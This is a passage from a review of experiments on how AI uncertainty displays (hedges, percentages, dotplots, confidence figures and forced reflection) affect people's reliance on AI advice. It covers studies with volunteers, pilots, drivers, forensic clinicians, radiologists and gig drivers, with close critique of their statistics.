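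The displays differed in more than their level of detail. Each had its own graphic, and the marks on words used token probabilities while the other two displays used the model's own statements. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own method and graphic in practice. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment compares three designs and cannot isolate the effect of detail. It is also unclear how much link clicks fell. The rate with the diagram was 32% in one analysis, but in another it was 12% when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong.

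### Why a display can replace checking

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a form of "internal verification". Reading arguments for and against a claim feels like checking it, and takes up time they might have spent on other sources. The groups did not differ detectably in how long they took, which fits this explanation.

An outside source can expose a mistake that the model has learned. If the model has learned that a dangerous drug is safe, it may also produce convincing arguments for that claim and express little uncertainty about them.

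Checking less is sometimes the right choice. The overseer in the earlier example loses 1 by checking and 5 by accepting a wrong answer, so she should skip the check whenever a calibrated display shows more than 80% confidence. But suppose the AI is right half the time and displays 90% for every answer. She then loses an average of 2.5 if she believes the display and checks nothing, compared with 1 if she checks everything. GPT-4o mini's uncertainty figures had not been tested for calibration on these questions, so participants had no good reason to let them replace a search.

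There is some evidence that people who saw the diagram were better at choosing which answers to check. They ran searches to check 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while the group with no display showed no significant difference. But they agreed with 52% of the wrong answers, the same as without a display. On a favourable reading, the diagram saved effort without reducing accuracy, but with 48 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop of several percentage points.

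### Words, numbers and highlights

None of these experiments compared a hedge with a percentage that expressed the same degree of doubt. The closest comparison is between the highlighted words and the bar, which gave a number for the whole answer. Neither improved accuracy, but only the highlights raised agreement, and only the bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

*U-Lens* (2026) argues that hedges may be intuitive because people already use language models by reading and writing. But readers interpret the same word differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a survey in which some readers took one probability word to mean almost no chance and others took it to mean about 50%. It also cites Smithson and colleagues, who found that people translate negative expressions into numbers less precisely than positive ones. "Unlikely" should therefore be vaguer than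 "likely".

Small differences in how people interpret even the word "likely" can change their decisions. If two overseers accept only answers with at least an 80% chance of being correct, the one who takes "likely" to mean 70% will check the answer and the one who takes it to mean 85% will accept it. Hedges can show which answers are more certain than others, as "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" did for Steyvers's participants, but an overseer with a particular threshold needs a number.

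### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A hedge could make people reject more answers without making them better at spotting errors. Poelitz and colleagues tested for this with 210 people who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task. In each exchange, a person described a piece and the AI reported that it had placed one. Participants then said whether they would accept the move. Most could not see the board. The AI had picked the right piece about 36% of the time.

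One group saw the AI's original messages, and another saw the same messages with a precise description of the piece. Two more groups saw the description and hedges. In one, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they added hedges wherever the model's stated probabilities were most spread out.

| Experiment and display | Accepted when AI was right | Accepted when AI was wrong | Gap in points |
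|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: group with no hedges | 89% | 67% | 22 |
| Answers with first-person hedges | 89% | 48% | 41 |
| Answers with impersonal hedges | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: no display | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Relations between claims | 82% | 52% | 30 |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 31 |
| Poelitz and colleagues: original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
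| Description added | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description and hedges only on errors | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |

The AI's description of its move alone cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, with almost no effect on acceptance of right ones. For example, someone who asked for a pink spiral can spot the mistake if the AI reports placing a blue one. Adding hedges to wrong moves cut their acceptance by another 21 points, but only an experimenter who already knows the answers can place hedges this accurately.

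When the hedges came from the model's own uncertainty, they lowered acceptance of right moves by about 18 points and of wrong moves by only 7. These hedges were barely better than random, since 69% of them fell on wrong moves and about 64% of all moves were wrong. The result is weak evidence against hedges based on a better signal. Poelitz and colleagues found one reason the signal was poor. When they added similar-looking pieces, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated uncertainty hardly changed. The model often gave a high probability to the wrong piece.

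The hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were also random, but they reduced acceptance mainly of wrong answers. The most likely reason is that those participants could search the web, while the people judging puzzle moves had no other source. A hedge seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it is accurate or if it prompts them to use a good independent source. Otherwise, it mostly makes them reject more answers, including right ones. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so a better test would give the same hedges to people with and without a search engine.

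Language models may also express doubt only rarely unless developers make them. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions with images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.5 and 16.7% for GPT-5. All three hedged less than 1% of the time.

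## Tests of the mental process: time, workload and forced reflection

The experiments so far show how displays change decisions, but mostly not why. Two hedges might lower acceptance by the same amount, one because it makes people think harder and the other because it makes them suspicious of every answer. On the dual-process account, a good display prompts slow reasoning or leaves more working memory free for it. To test this, researchers have to measure or intervene in what happens between the display and the decision.

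### What each tool can show

| Tool | What researchers do | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Record how long each decision takes | Whether a display slows people down | More to read, more caution or weaker evidence |
| Second task | Ask people to remember digits or a pattern while they decide | Whether the decision depends on working memory | People neglect one task for the other |
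| Time pressure | Limit the time for each decision | Whether a format needs time to work | People reason in the same way but stop sooner |
| Eye tracking | Record where people look and for how long | Which parts of a display people examine, and in what order | People can look at a number without using it |
| NASA-TLX | Ask people to rate their workload | How demanding the task felt | Mood, success at the task or liking for the display |

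Of these tools, only a second task and time pressure interfere with reasoning, so they provide the strongest evidence that a decision depends on reasoning. The other tools show what accompanies a decision.

The NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) is a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. It is cheap and easy to use, but the answers can be hard to interpret. *UncertaintyVis* (2026) describes a system that turns text into charts while keeping the text's hedges. Ratings of mental demand and effort were lower when the charts showed uncertainty, but both differences were just short of statistical significance. The other four scales showed no clear difference (p = 0.26 to 0.75). The paper describes the results for mental demand and effort as a consistent pattern, but the same people rated both scales after the same task, so the second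 result adds little evidence to the first.

*Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023) combined three measures of load. Participants solved probability problems using text, a grid of icons or both, and in one part of the experiment they also had to remember a pattern of four dots. The researchers also measured working memory capacity and asked participants to rate their workload. Among people with low capacity, ratings of physical demand differed between icons alone and icons with text (p = 0.011). Reading a screen takes almost no physical effort, so some people probably use the scales to express a general impression of the task.

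### Remembering digits while reading uncertainty bands

*Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (Zhou, Arshad and colleagues, 2017) combined different graphs with a memory task. Forty-two people planned budgets for inspecting water pipes. They saw a graph of how many pipe failures each of two models would detect, chose a model and estimated how much pipe to inspect. An automated assistant recommended an answer, which they could adopt or replace. The graph showed plain lines, two separate bands of uncertainty, or two bands with one inside the other. Meanwhile, participants had to remember three, five, seven or nine random digits. Each person did 36 of these tasks and rated their trust in the recommendation after each one.

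According to the abstract, showing uncertainty raised trust under low load and lowered it under high load. The statistical tests support only part of this claim. When people had three digits to remember, they trusted the assistant more with overlapping bands than with separate ones, but the paper reports no significant gain over plain lines. When they had nine digits to remember, they trusted it less with separate bands than with plain lines. Trust with overlapping bands was also lower at nine digits than at three (p < 0.001), which is the best evidence that load matters because it compares the same display at two levels of load.

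Zhou and colleagues call the separate bands "risk", meaning known probabilities, and the overlapping bands "ambiguity", meaning unknown ones. But both graphs show the same kind of interval, and the separate bands just make it obvious which model is better. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about known and unknown probabilities.

The experiment also does not show whether people rely on machines more when they are occupied with another mental task. If people keep their fast answer unless they stop to reason, those remembering nine digits should accept more recommendations. Their trust fell, but the published results do not cover reliance. Remembering digits also mainly occupies verbal memory, so it may interfere little with reading a graph.

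### Who finds dotplots easier

If dotplots work by reducing the load on working memory, they should most help people with low working memory capacity. *Examining Effort in 1D Uncertainty Communication Using Individual Differences in Working Memory* (Castro, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2021) compared quantile dotplots, density curves, intervals, text and plots that showed only an average. The researchers measured each person's working memory capacity and collected NASA-TLX workload ratings.

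People made more accurate judgements with dotplots and density curves than with the other three formats, and found them less effort to use. They were also more likely to describe a strategy that took uncertainty into account. This supports the idea that a display can reduce the reader's mental effort. However, one of the other formats, an average alone, contains no information about uncertainty, so part of the advantage over it must come from the extra information in the dotplots and density curves.

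The comparison between dotplots and density curves went against the simple prediction. People with high capacity did better with dotplots and found them less effortful, while people with low capacity did equally well with both. This is possibly because counting dots takes working memory, as the reader has to keep count while remembering where to stop. Or people with high capacity may be better with numbers, and more likely to realise that they can count the dots.

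A second task could help separate these explanations. Giving high-capacity people digits to remember should remove their advantage with dotplots if it comes from spare working memory, but leave most of it if it comes from knowing how to read the plot. Castro and colleagues measured capacity but did not vary it, so their results fit both explanations.

Formats don't always differ in workload. Markus and colleagues, for example, found no difference in rated workload between decimals and traffic lights.

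### High confidence makes decisions feel easier

The confidence figure itself may affect workload as much as the format does. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no AI, and the others saw an AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy of 83%, in most cases with an explanation. After each loan, participants rated the decision's difficulty from 1 to 7.

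When the AI's confidence was high (68% to 85%), the odds that people agreed with it were about 3.4 times as high as when its confidence was low (9% to 43%), a difference that would raise agreement from 50% to 77%. People also rated the high-confidence decisions about 0.4 points easier. The dual-process account predicts both results, since low confidence gives people a reason to think rather than take the prediction as an easy answer.

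But each loan had a fixed confidence level, and a model may be most confident about the loans that people also find easy to judge. If the people who worked without AI also found the high-confidence loans easier, the loans themselves, rather than the displayed confidence, would explain the difference in difficulty.

Relying more on the confident predictions was also a mistake in this experiment, because the AI was right on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. The researchers had chosen the loans to include many errors. Cau and Spano calculated the confidence figures from the model's epistemic uncertainty and rescaled them to a scale of 0 to 100, so the figures were not probabilities of being right. If a prediction with two possible answers really had a 9% chance of being right, the best response would be to choose the other answer.

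People may not have noticed how much the confidence figure influenced them. Those who saw explanations ranked the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, as a group, as less important to their decisions than either the explanation or the loan details. Asking people what information they used is therefore a weak test of how a display works.

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, presented at the International Conference on Information Systems, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) tried to trace the whole path from the display of uncertainty to reliance on the AI. In their experiment, 101 health professionals and advanced medical students received diagnostic recommendations from an AI, accompanied by no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts improved participants' cognitive load and their mental models (their understanding of what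 the AI could and could not do). The large amount did not make the AI seem more transparent.

The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the display's effect passed through each of these factors. In its simplest form, the calculation is

mediated effect = a × b,

where a is the display's effect on load, and b is the relation between load and appropriate reliance among people who saw the same display. Suppose the display lowers rated load by 1 point, and people who report 1 point less load score 4 points higher on appropriate reliance. The mediated effect is then (−1) × (−4), or 4 points. Jaki and colleagues found significant mediated effects for load and mental models, but not for perceived transparency.

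Only the first number in this calculation comes from a randomised comparison. A skilled diagnostician may find the task easier and also catch more of the AI's errors, which would link low load to good reliance even if load had no effect on decisions. To rule this out, the researchers would have to vary load separately from the display.

Jaki and colleagues recommend moderate amounts of uncertainty information, but their results don't clearly favour moderate over large amounts. Both improved the two factors that seemed to matter, and the large amount fell short on transparency, which didn't seem to. The finding that extra information need not add to mental load is more secure. A doctor who sees which diagnoses are doubtful no longer has to work that out alone.

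### Why slower decisions do not prove slow reasoning

In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Prabhudesai, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that people without specialist training slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw the uncertainty of a model's predictions. This fits the dual-process account, but slowing down does not by itself show that someone reasoned differently.

The simplest alternative explanation is that the display takes longer to read. Someone who reads 240 words a minute spends an extra 7.5 seconds on a 30-word note about uncertainty, even if they ignore it when deciding.

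The evidence-accumulation models described earlier provide two more explanations. In the version called the linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for each answer builds up at a steady rate until one answer reaches its threshold. Leaving aside the time needed to see the screen and press a key,

decision time = distance to threshold / rate of accumulation.

If the distance is 4 units and the rate is 4 units a second, the decision takes one second. It takes 1.1 seconds if the person becomes more cautious and the distance rises to 4.4, or if the evidence becomes harder to read and the rate falls to about 3.6. Neither explanation for the slower decision requires a second kind of reasoning. More caution should make answers more accurate, whereas weaker evidence for the right answer should make them less accurate, so researchers need to analyse times and answers together.

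van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, used this method to study algorithm aversion, the reluctance to take advice from an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. In two experiments, each with 46 people recruited online, participants looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The researchers said that the advice came from an AI in one half of the experiment and from people in the other. These people were other participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second. The advice was right in about 65% of cases in the first and 60% in the second.

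Participants took longer to respond to AI advice than to human advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, this delay came from higher thresholds, and the estimated rate at which evidence accumulated was about the same for both kinds of advice. For example, when people in the first experiment agreed with correct advice, the estimated distance to the threshold was 3.51 units for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice, at a rate of 4.01 units a second. The extra 0.39 units take about 97 milliseconds, close to the observed 90.

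The evidence for higher thresholds was weaker in the second experiment. The researchers estimated the probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice in each of four situations, with 50% meaning no evidence either way. These probabilities ranged from 82% to 99% in the first experiment and from 31% to 83% in the second. People's general tendency to agree with advice was 5 to 30 times as large as the effect of the advice's source.

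The extra caution did not detectably improve people's answers. In the first experiment, agreement did not depend on the source of the advice. In the second, people accepted correct advice that a bone was not broken 88% of the time when it came from the AI and 92% when it came from radiologists. Higher thresholds alone should have made people more accurate, so something else probably affected their answers. Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that evidence may have accumulated more slowly for unbroken bones, but they had too little data to test this.

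Caution describes the delay better than the researchers' description, increased deliberation, because less than a tenth of a second is too short for much step-by-step reasoning.

Neither experiment showed participants any uncertainty, but the same method could test how a confidence figure affects their decisions. Changing "Benign, 95%" to "Benign, 72%" might raise a doctor's threshold, so that she examines the mole for longer and catches more errors. Or it might move her starting point away from agreement, so that she rejects more predictions, right and wrong, without examining the mole any better. Researchers could distinguish these effects by analysing accuracy and response times together.

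Equal response times are also inconclusive. Marusich and colleagues detected no difference in response time between their four displays, but people can spend the same amount of time on different things, such as studying the graph or studying the case.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing is a more direct way to change how people reason. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements. In *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, Jessica Hullman (2022) notes that researchers also propose such measures to stop people sharing misinformation or making careless decisions about computer security.

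In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of forcing people to reflect on suggestions from a simulated AI. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, with or without a message about its confidence. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. Each person used two designs.

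| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the task difficult (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
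| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing people to reflect lowered overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who worked alone. The confidence message made no detectable difference when people saw the advice immediately. The message appeared only when the AI was uncertain, so the comparison is weak evidence of what showing confidence for every suggestion would do.

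Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must also have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the meals, and the figures imply that people found the right ingredient on about 72% of those meals with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. If forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, it helps overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. This break-even point is rough, since a small change in the overall accuracy figures would change it considerably. But it suggests that forcing people to think about every suggestion from a very accurate AI could lower their overall accuracy.

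It is also unclear whether forcing worked through slow reasoning. People who never clicked for the advice could not follow it, however hard they thought, and those who answered first had an answer of their own to defend. The three designs did not differ significantly, and people rated the task as no more difficult with forcing than without it. The dual-process account has some support, since people who found the task harder also did better when the AI was wrong. A stronger test would have people remember digits while they do the task. If forcing works by making them reason slowly, this should remove most of its benefit.

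Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people dislike the designs that protect them best, but of the ratings in the table, only complexity differed significantly between forcing and immediate advice. People who performed better when the AI was wrong did trust and like it less, but with good reason, because they had noticed more of its mistakes.

The researchers also compared people who scored high and low on need for cognition, which measures how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. With forcing, both groups found the right ingredient much more often when the AI was wrong, up from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. For the complete decision, which included the replacement, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to 6%, but only the high scorers' gain was significant. This is weak evidence that forcing helps high scorers more, because the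 published standard errors suggest that the six-point difference between the gains could easily be due to chance.

With immediate advice, high scorers chose the AI's wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for low scorers, who more often made a different mistake. High scorers enjoy thinking, which may lead them to read the AI's explanation closely and find it convincing. They trusted and liked the AI less with forcing, whereas low scorers' ratings did not change significantly. Cau and Spano, who used no forcing, detected no difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or load.

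Another way to make people think is to leave gaps in an explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others corrected mistakes in short texts. Both groups received suggestions from an AI. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If extra thinking were the main benefit, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance at least as much. Full explanations may have worked better because they made the suggestions easier to check.

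Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one expert's view that doctors and judges may accept the extra effort of forced reflection, while consumers usually abandon systems that demand it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the AI's uncertainty to choose the cases where forcing people to think is most likely to help. This would save effort, but it would miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence, like the misclassified melanoma in Cao and colleagues' experiment.

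### Citing the theory and testing it

Many researchers use dual-process theory to interpret their results without testing it. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an "interpretive lens" for an experiment in which 200 people, some of whom saw explanations, classified prices with an AI's help. Seeing the AI as more transparent was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to wrong advice. But it was also associated with trusting the AI's competence more and assigning it more responsibility, which were associated with more of these switches.

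These results could be correct and still not be evidence about fast and slow reasoning. A supporter of the theory could say that explanations prompted slow reasoning if they had only reduced harmful switches, or that they encouraged a quick judgement that the AI was competent if they had only increased such switches. To test the theory, Matschak and colleagues would have had to measure or vary something that distinguishes fast from slow reasoning, such as the working memory available for the task.

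Experiments that come closer to testing the account support it only modestly. With one display, people's trust fell when their mental workload increased, and forcing people to reflect reduced overreliance. But readers with low working memory capacity gained no extra benefit from dotplots, and forced reflection did not make the task feel harder. None of these experiments tested whether the gap between formats widens when people have less time, or compared a second task that occupies verbal memory with one that occupies spatial memory.

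The earlier drug example suggests a better test. Researchers could show each clinician either an interval or a dotplot, give half of each group digits to remember, and score their decisions about blood tests. Suppose accuracy without digits is 75% with the interval and 80% with the dotplot, and remembering digits lowers these figures to 60% and 75%. The gap between formats would grow from 5 points to 15. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, an experiment would need about 180 people for an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point change. Detecting a simple 10-point difference between two formats would take about 45 people.

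Either result would matter to designers. If the gap grows under load, dotplots are most useful in a busy clinic. If it shrinks, because counting dots also takes working memory, experiments with undistracted volunteers overstate how much dotplots would help there.

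## Trained professionals, simulators and systems in use

Most participants in the experiments so far were online volunteers working outside their own field. Pilots, psychiatrists and radiologists often know things about a case that are not in the model's data, and they have habits formed over years. Some of them supervise a system for hours at a time instead of judging one prediction after another. A display that helped volunteers might therefore help professionals either less or more.

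Only two studies below varied the display format, one with forensic clinicians and the other with gig drivers. The simulator experiments and a study of radiologists varied whether people saw a machine's confidence for each case. A small study of medical experts showed everyone the same kind of uncertainty score. The records from a child-welfare hotline and chatbots show only what people did with systems already in use.

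### Pilots and an icing aid

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, or lose lift. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite control movements, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis may make the stall worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing.

Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its confidence, updated throughout the flight, and how that confidence had changed. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

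The reversals suggest a benefit that would not show up in an experiment where people make one final choice. Suppose an aid is right on 70% of approaches, and its calibrated confidence is 95% on half of them and 45% on the other half. If there are only two possible diagnoses, a pilot who knows only the overall figure should always follow the aid, and her first response will be right 70% of the time. A pilot who sees the confidence can do the opposite whenever it is 45%, but this raises her success rate only to 75%. The larger gain may come afterwards, because she knows which of her responses had only a 55% chance of being right and can watch for signs that she should switch.

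An experiment with 15 pilots in each group needs a difference of about one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is nearly four times the benefit of displayed uncertainty in the first experiment by Marusich and colleagues. As with other small experiments, the true benefit may be smaller than the measured one. All the pilots who saw updated confidence saw it in the same format, so a plain number might have worked as well.

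### Drivers of partly automated cars

Some cars can drive themselves most of the time but need the driver to take over at short notice. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a symbol of a face with an uncertain expression, which appeared in unclear situations. Drivers in a simulator did other tasks while the car drove. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision than those without it. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit an obstacle if neither changed speed. Drivers with the symbol also trusted the automation more, perhaps because they could tell when it needed watching.

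*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, describes a similar experiment in which Helldin and colleagues showed uncertainty to drivers as a row of seven bars. Drivers who saw the bars spent longer looking away from the road than other drivers, but took over faster. The bars seem to have helped them choose times when the automation was reliable, when it is sensible to look away.

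Kunze and colleagues also ran their own experiment to measure how much attention such a display takes. The 34 participants, all ordinary drivers, sat in a mock-up Land Rover. For 20 minutes the car drove itself along a simulated motorway at 70 mph while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog made the automation less certain. One group saw a stylised heartbeat whose rate rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened, and the other saw no uncertainty display. In the thickest fog, an alarm signalled drivers to take control seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle.

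| | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.6 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |
| Time from alarm to first reaction | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

Drivers with the display had a wider safety margin and swerved less sharply, and both differences were statistically significant. They did not react detectably sooner. They were probably better prepared when the alarm sounded. In the 40 seconds before it, they shifted about 22% of their time from the tablet to the road. When the researchers paused the simulation earlier in the drive and asked about the surrounding traffic, drivers with the display also answered more questions correctly.

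But drivers with the display found that the drive took more effort, and they got less done on the tablet, even in clear weather. Before the alarm, they looked at the display about 12% of the time. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Monitoring an uncertainty display as well as the machine takes extra effort, even when the machine is working well.

Drivers could also see the fog through the windscreen, so the heartbeat display gave them little new information. Yet drivers without it trusted the automation equally in clear weather and thick fog. Either they did not realise that fog affected the car's sensors, or they were too busy with the tablet to think about it. The display also flashed red for half a second whenever the displayed heart rate rose. A flashing warning with no heartbeat might have worked just as well, and drivers would not have needed to check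 it constantly.

The only failure in the experiment came when the display showed the highest uncertainty. The results therefore can't show what happens when the automation fails with the heartbeat at 50, the equivalent of a confident wrong diagnosis. Drivers who had learned to look away at 50 might react later than drivers with no display. The drivers in the experiment had also just practised emergency manoeuvres, whereas a real car might go months without a failure. Kunze and colleagues cite a study in which people who monitored such displays for a long time began to miss changes.

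### Forensic clinicians and the risk of violence

The clearest evidence that format alone can change a professional's judgement comes from psychiatry. Forensic clinicians assess whether patients are likely to harm someone after leaving hospital as part of their work. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000), Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor sent case summaries of patients with mental disorders to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied.

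Clinicians judged a risk to be much higher when it was stated as a frequency than when it was stated as a comparable probability. In *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up to this research, clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely".

A rational clinician would treat the two statements alike, but the result does not show which format leads to better decisions. Suppose that discharging a patient who then harms someone is L times as bad as keeping a harmless patient in hospital. The clinician should keep the patient if the probability of violence is above 1/(1 + L). She should therefore discharge a patient with a 20% risk if L is 3, which makes the threshold 25%, but keep him if L is 9, which makes it 10%. Stating the risk as a frequency would make her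 more likely to keep him, which would be a mistake if L is 3 but the right decision if L is 9.

Slovic and colleagues suggest that frequencies are more frightening because they make people picture the violent patients. This could explain why the road-salting students made about equally good decisions with percentages and frequencies, since 20 frosty nights are not frightening to picture. If the explanation is right, a vivid description of the violence should also make clinicians more cautious, whether the risk is given as a percentage or a frequency.

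Frequencies had the opposite effect when clinicians estimated the risk themselves. Those who answered on a frequency scale gave lower estimates, on average, than those who answered on a probability scale. Clinicians also judged patients less likely to cause harm when the scale offered more choices among small probabilities, and instruction in making such judgements did not remove this effect.

This could cause problems for systems that ask for an overseer's own estimate before showing the machine's. For example, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's method calibrates an AI separately for each level of human confidence. If that confidence depends partly on how the answer scale is drawn, developers would have to recalibrate the AI whenever they redesigned the scale.

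The clinicians judged written cases by post, and 72% of those contacted did not reply. A clinician who has met the patient and will have to defend the decision in court may pay less attention to how a number is worded.

### Radiologists and blood specialists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed radiologists an AI's probabilities for conditions that might be visible in chest X-rays. On average, the probabilities did not improve their diagnoses, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

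For example, suppose a condition is equally likely to be present or absent before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and thinks there is an 80% chance that the condition is present, and the AI gives the same figure. If the two judgements were independent, each would multiply the odds by four, giving odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both rest entirely on the same shadow, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 80%. Showing the AI's figure as a frequency or a dotplot would not help the radiologist work out how much of its evidence she had already counted.

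Experts who see a model's uncertainty score may still accept its errors. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, asked five medical experts whether they agreed with a model's classification of nine images of blood cells, each shown with a score for the model's uncertainty. The model misclassified six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those six (40%).

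Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent overreliance, and the experts in their study did still accept some errors. But every expert saw the scores, so the study cannot show whether the scores helped. Without them, the experts might have agreed with more of the wrong predictions, or with fewer.

The choice of images also made errors hard to spot, because three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores. In the researchers' wider tests on blood cells, only about 0.3% of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty scores were wrong, so trusting a low score would normally be sensible. But in the study with experts, half of the low-uncertainty predictions were wrong. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 agreements were with these low-uncertainty errors.

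Five people are too few to show how medical experts in general behave. If the 30 responses were independent, the 95% interval for the rate of agreement would run from about 25% to 58%, but they are not, because each expert gave six of them. The 12 agreements could have come from two experts who accepted every wrong prediction while the other three accepted none. The 95% interval for the share of all experts who trust the model blindly would then run from 5% to 85%. The 40% rate of agreement also can't safely be compared with the results for the untrained people who judged moles in the experiment by Cao and colleagues, because the images, models and questions were all different.

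After giving their first opinion, the experts saw which parts of the image had contributed most to the uncertainty. This usually raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong ones with a high uncertainty score. The results were mixed for wrong predictions with a low uncertainty score. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction, and in all four they said this was because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image, though such a match is poor evidence that the cell was classified correctly.

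Such explanations may be more useful for deciding what to check. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man, with a total uncertainty of 0.916. More than half of this uncertainty came from the answer "yes" to whether he smoked. An oncologist who saw the breakdown said a yes or no was not enough and doctors needed to know how much he smoked. She could have learned from a percentage alone that the prediction was doubtful, but not what to ask the patient.

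### Gig drivers and their earnings

Gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, usually can't know in advance how much an hour's work will pay. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings. The estimates were averages of what other drivers had earned at the same hour on the same weekday. Drivers used the tool for up to seven working days and answered a short survey after each one.

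All the drivers saw hourly earnings estimates. One group also saw a single average for the week, and another saw an average for each day. A third saw ranges for the week and for each hour, from a bad result (the 10th percentile) to a good one (the 90th). The fourth saw the same ranges, but read what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of "it is estimated that you will earn".

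The last two columns of the table show the statistical model's estimates for days when drivers felt they had earned less than the tool estimated.

| Display | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Trust during use (1 to 5) | Kept or increased their reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly average | 3.3 | 3.2 | 32% |
| Daily averages | 3.6 | 3.1 | 60% |
| Ranges | 4.2 | 3.5 | 50% |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.4 | 2.8 | 59% |

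Before using the tool, drivers trusted it significantly more when it showed ranges than when it showed a weekly average, but hedged wording cancelled the gain. Drivers who saw daily averages or hedged ranges were significantly more likely to keep using the tool than those who saw a weekly average, although they trusted it no more. The group with the lowest trust during use had almost the highest reliance, which supports the distinction between trust and reliance.

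The evidence for these differences is weak. Each group had only about 13 drivers, and Chen and colleagues made six comparisons between groups for each measure. Correcting for six comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, but the smallest p-value for trust before use or for reliance was 0.028. The study also measured reliance by whether drivers said they would keep using the tool and then completed the next day's survey. Drivers who got tired of surveys therefore counted as relying less, and drivers could count as relying fully even if they ignored the recommended hours.

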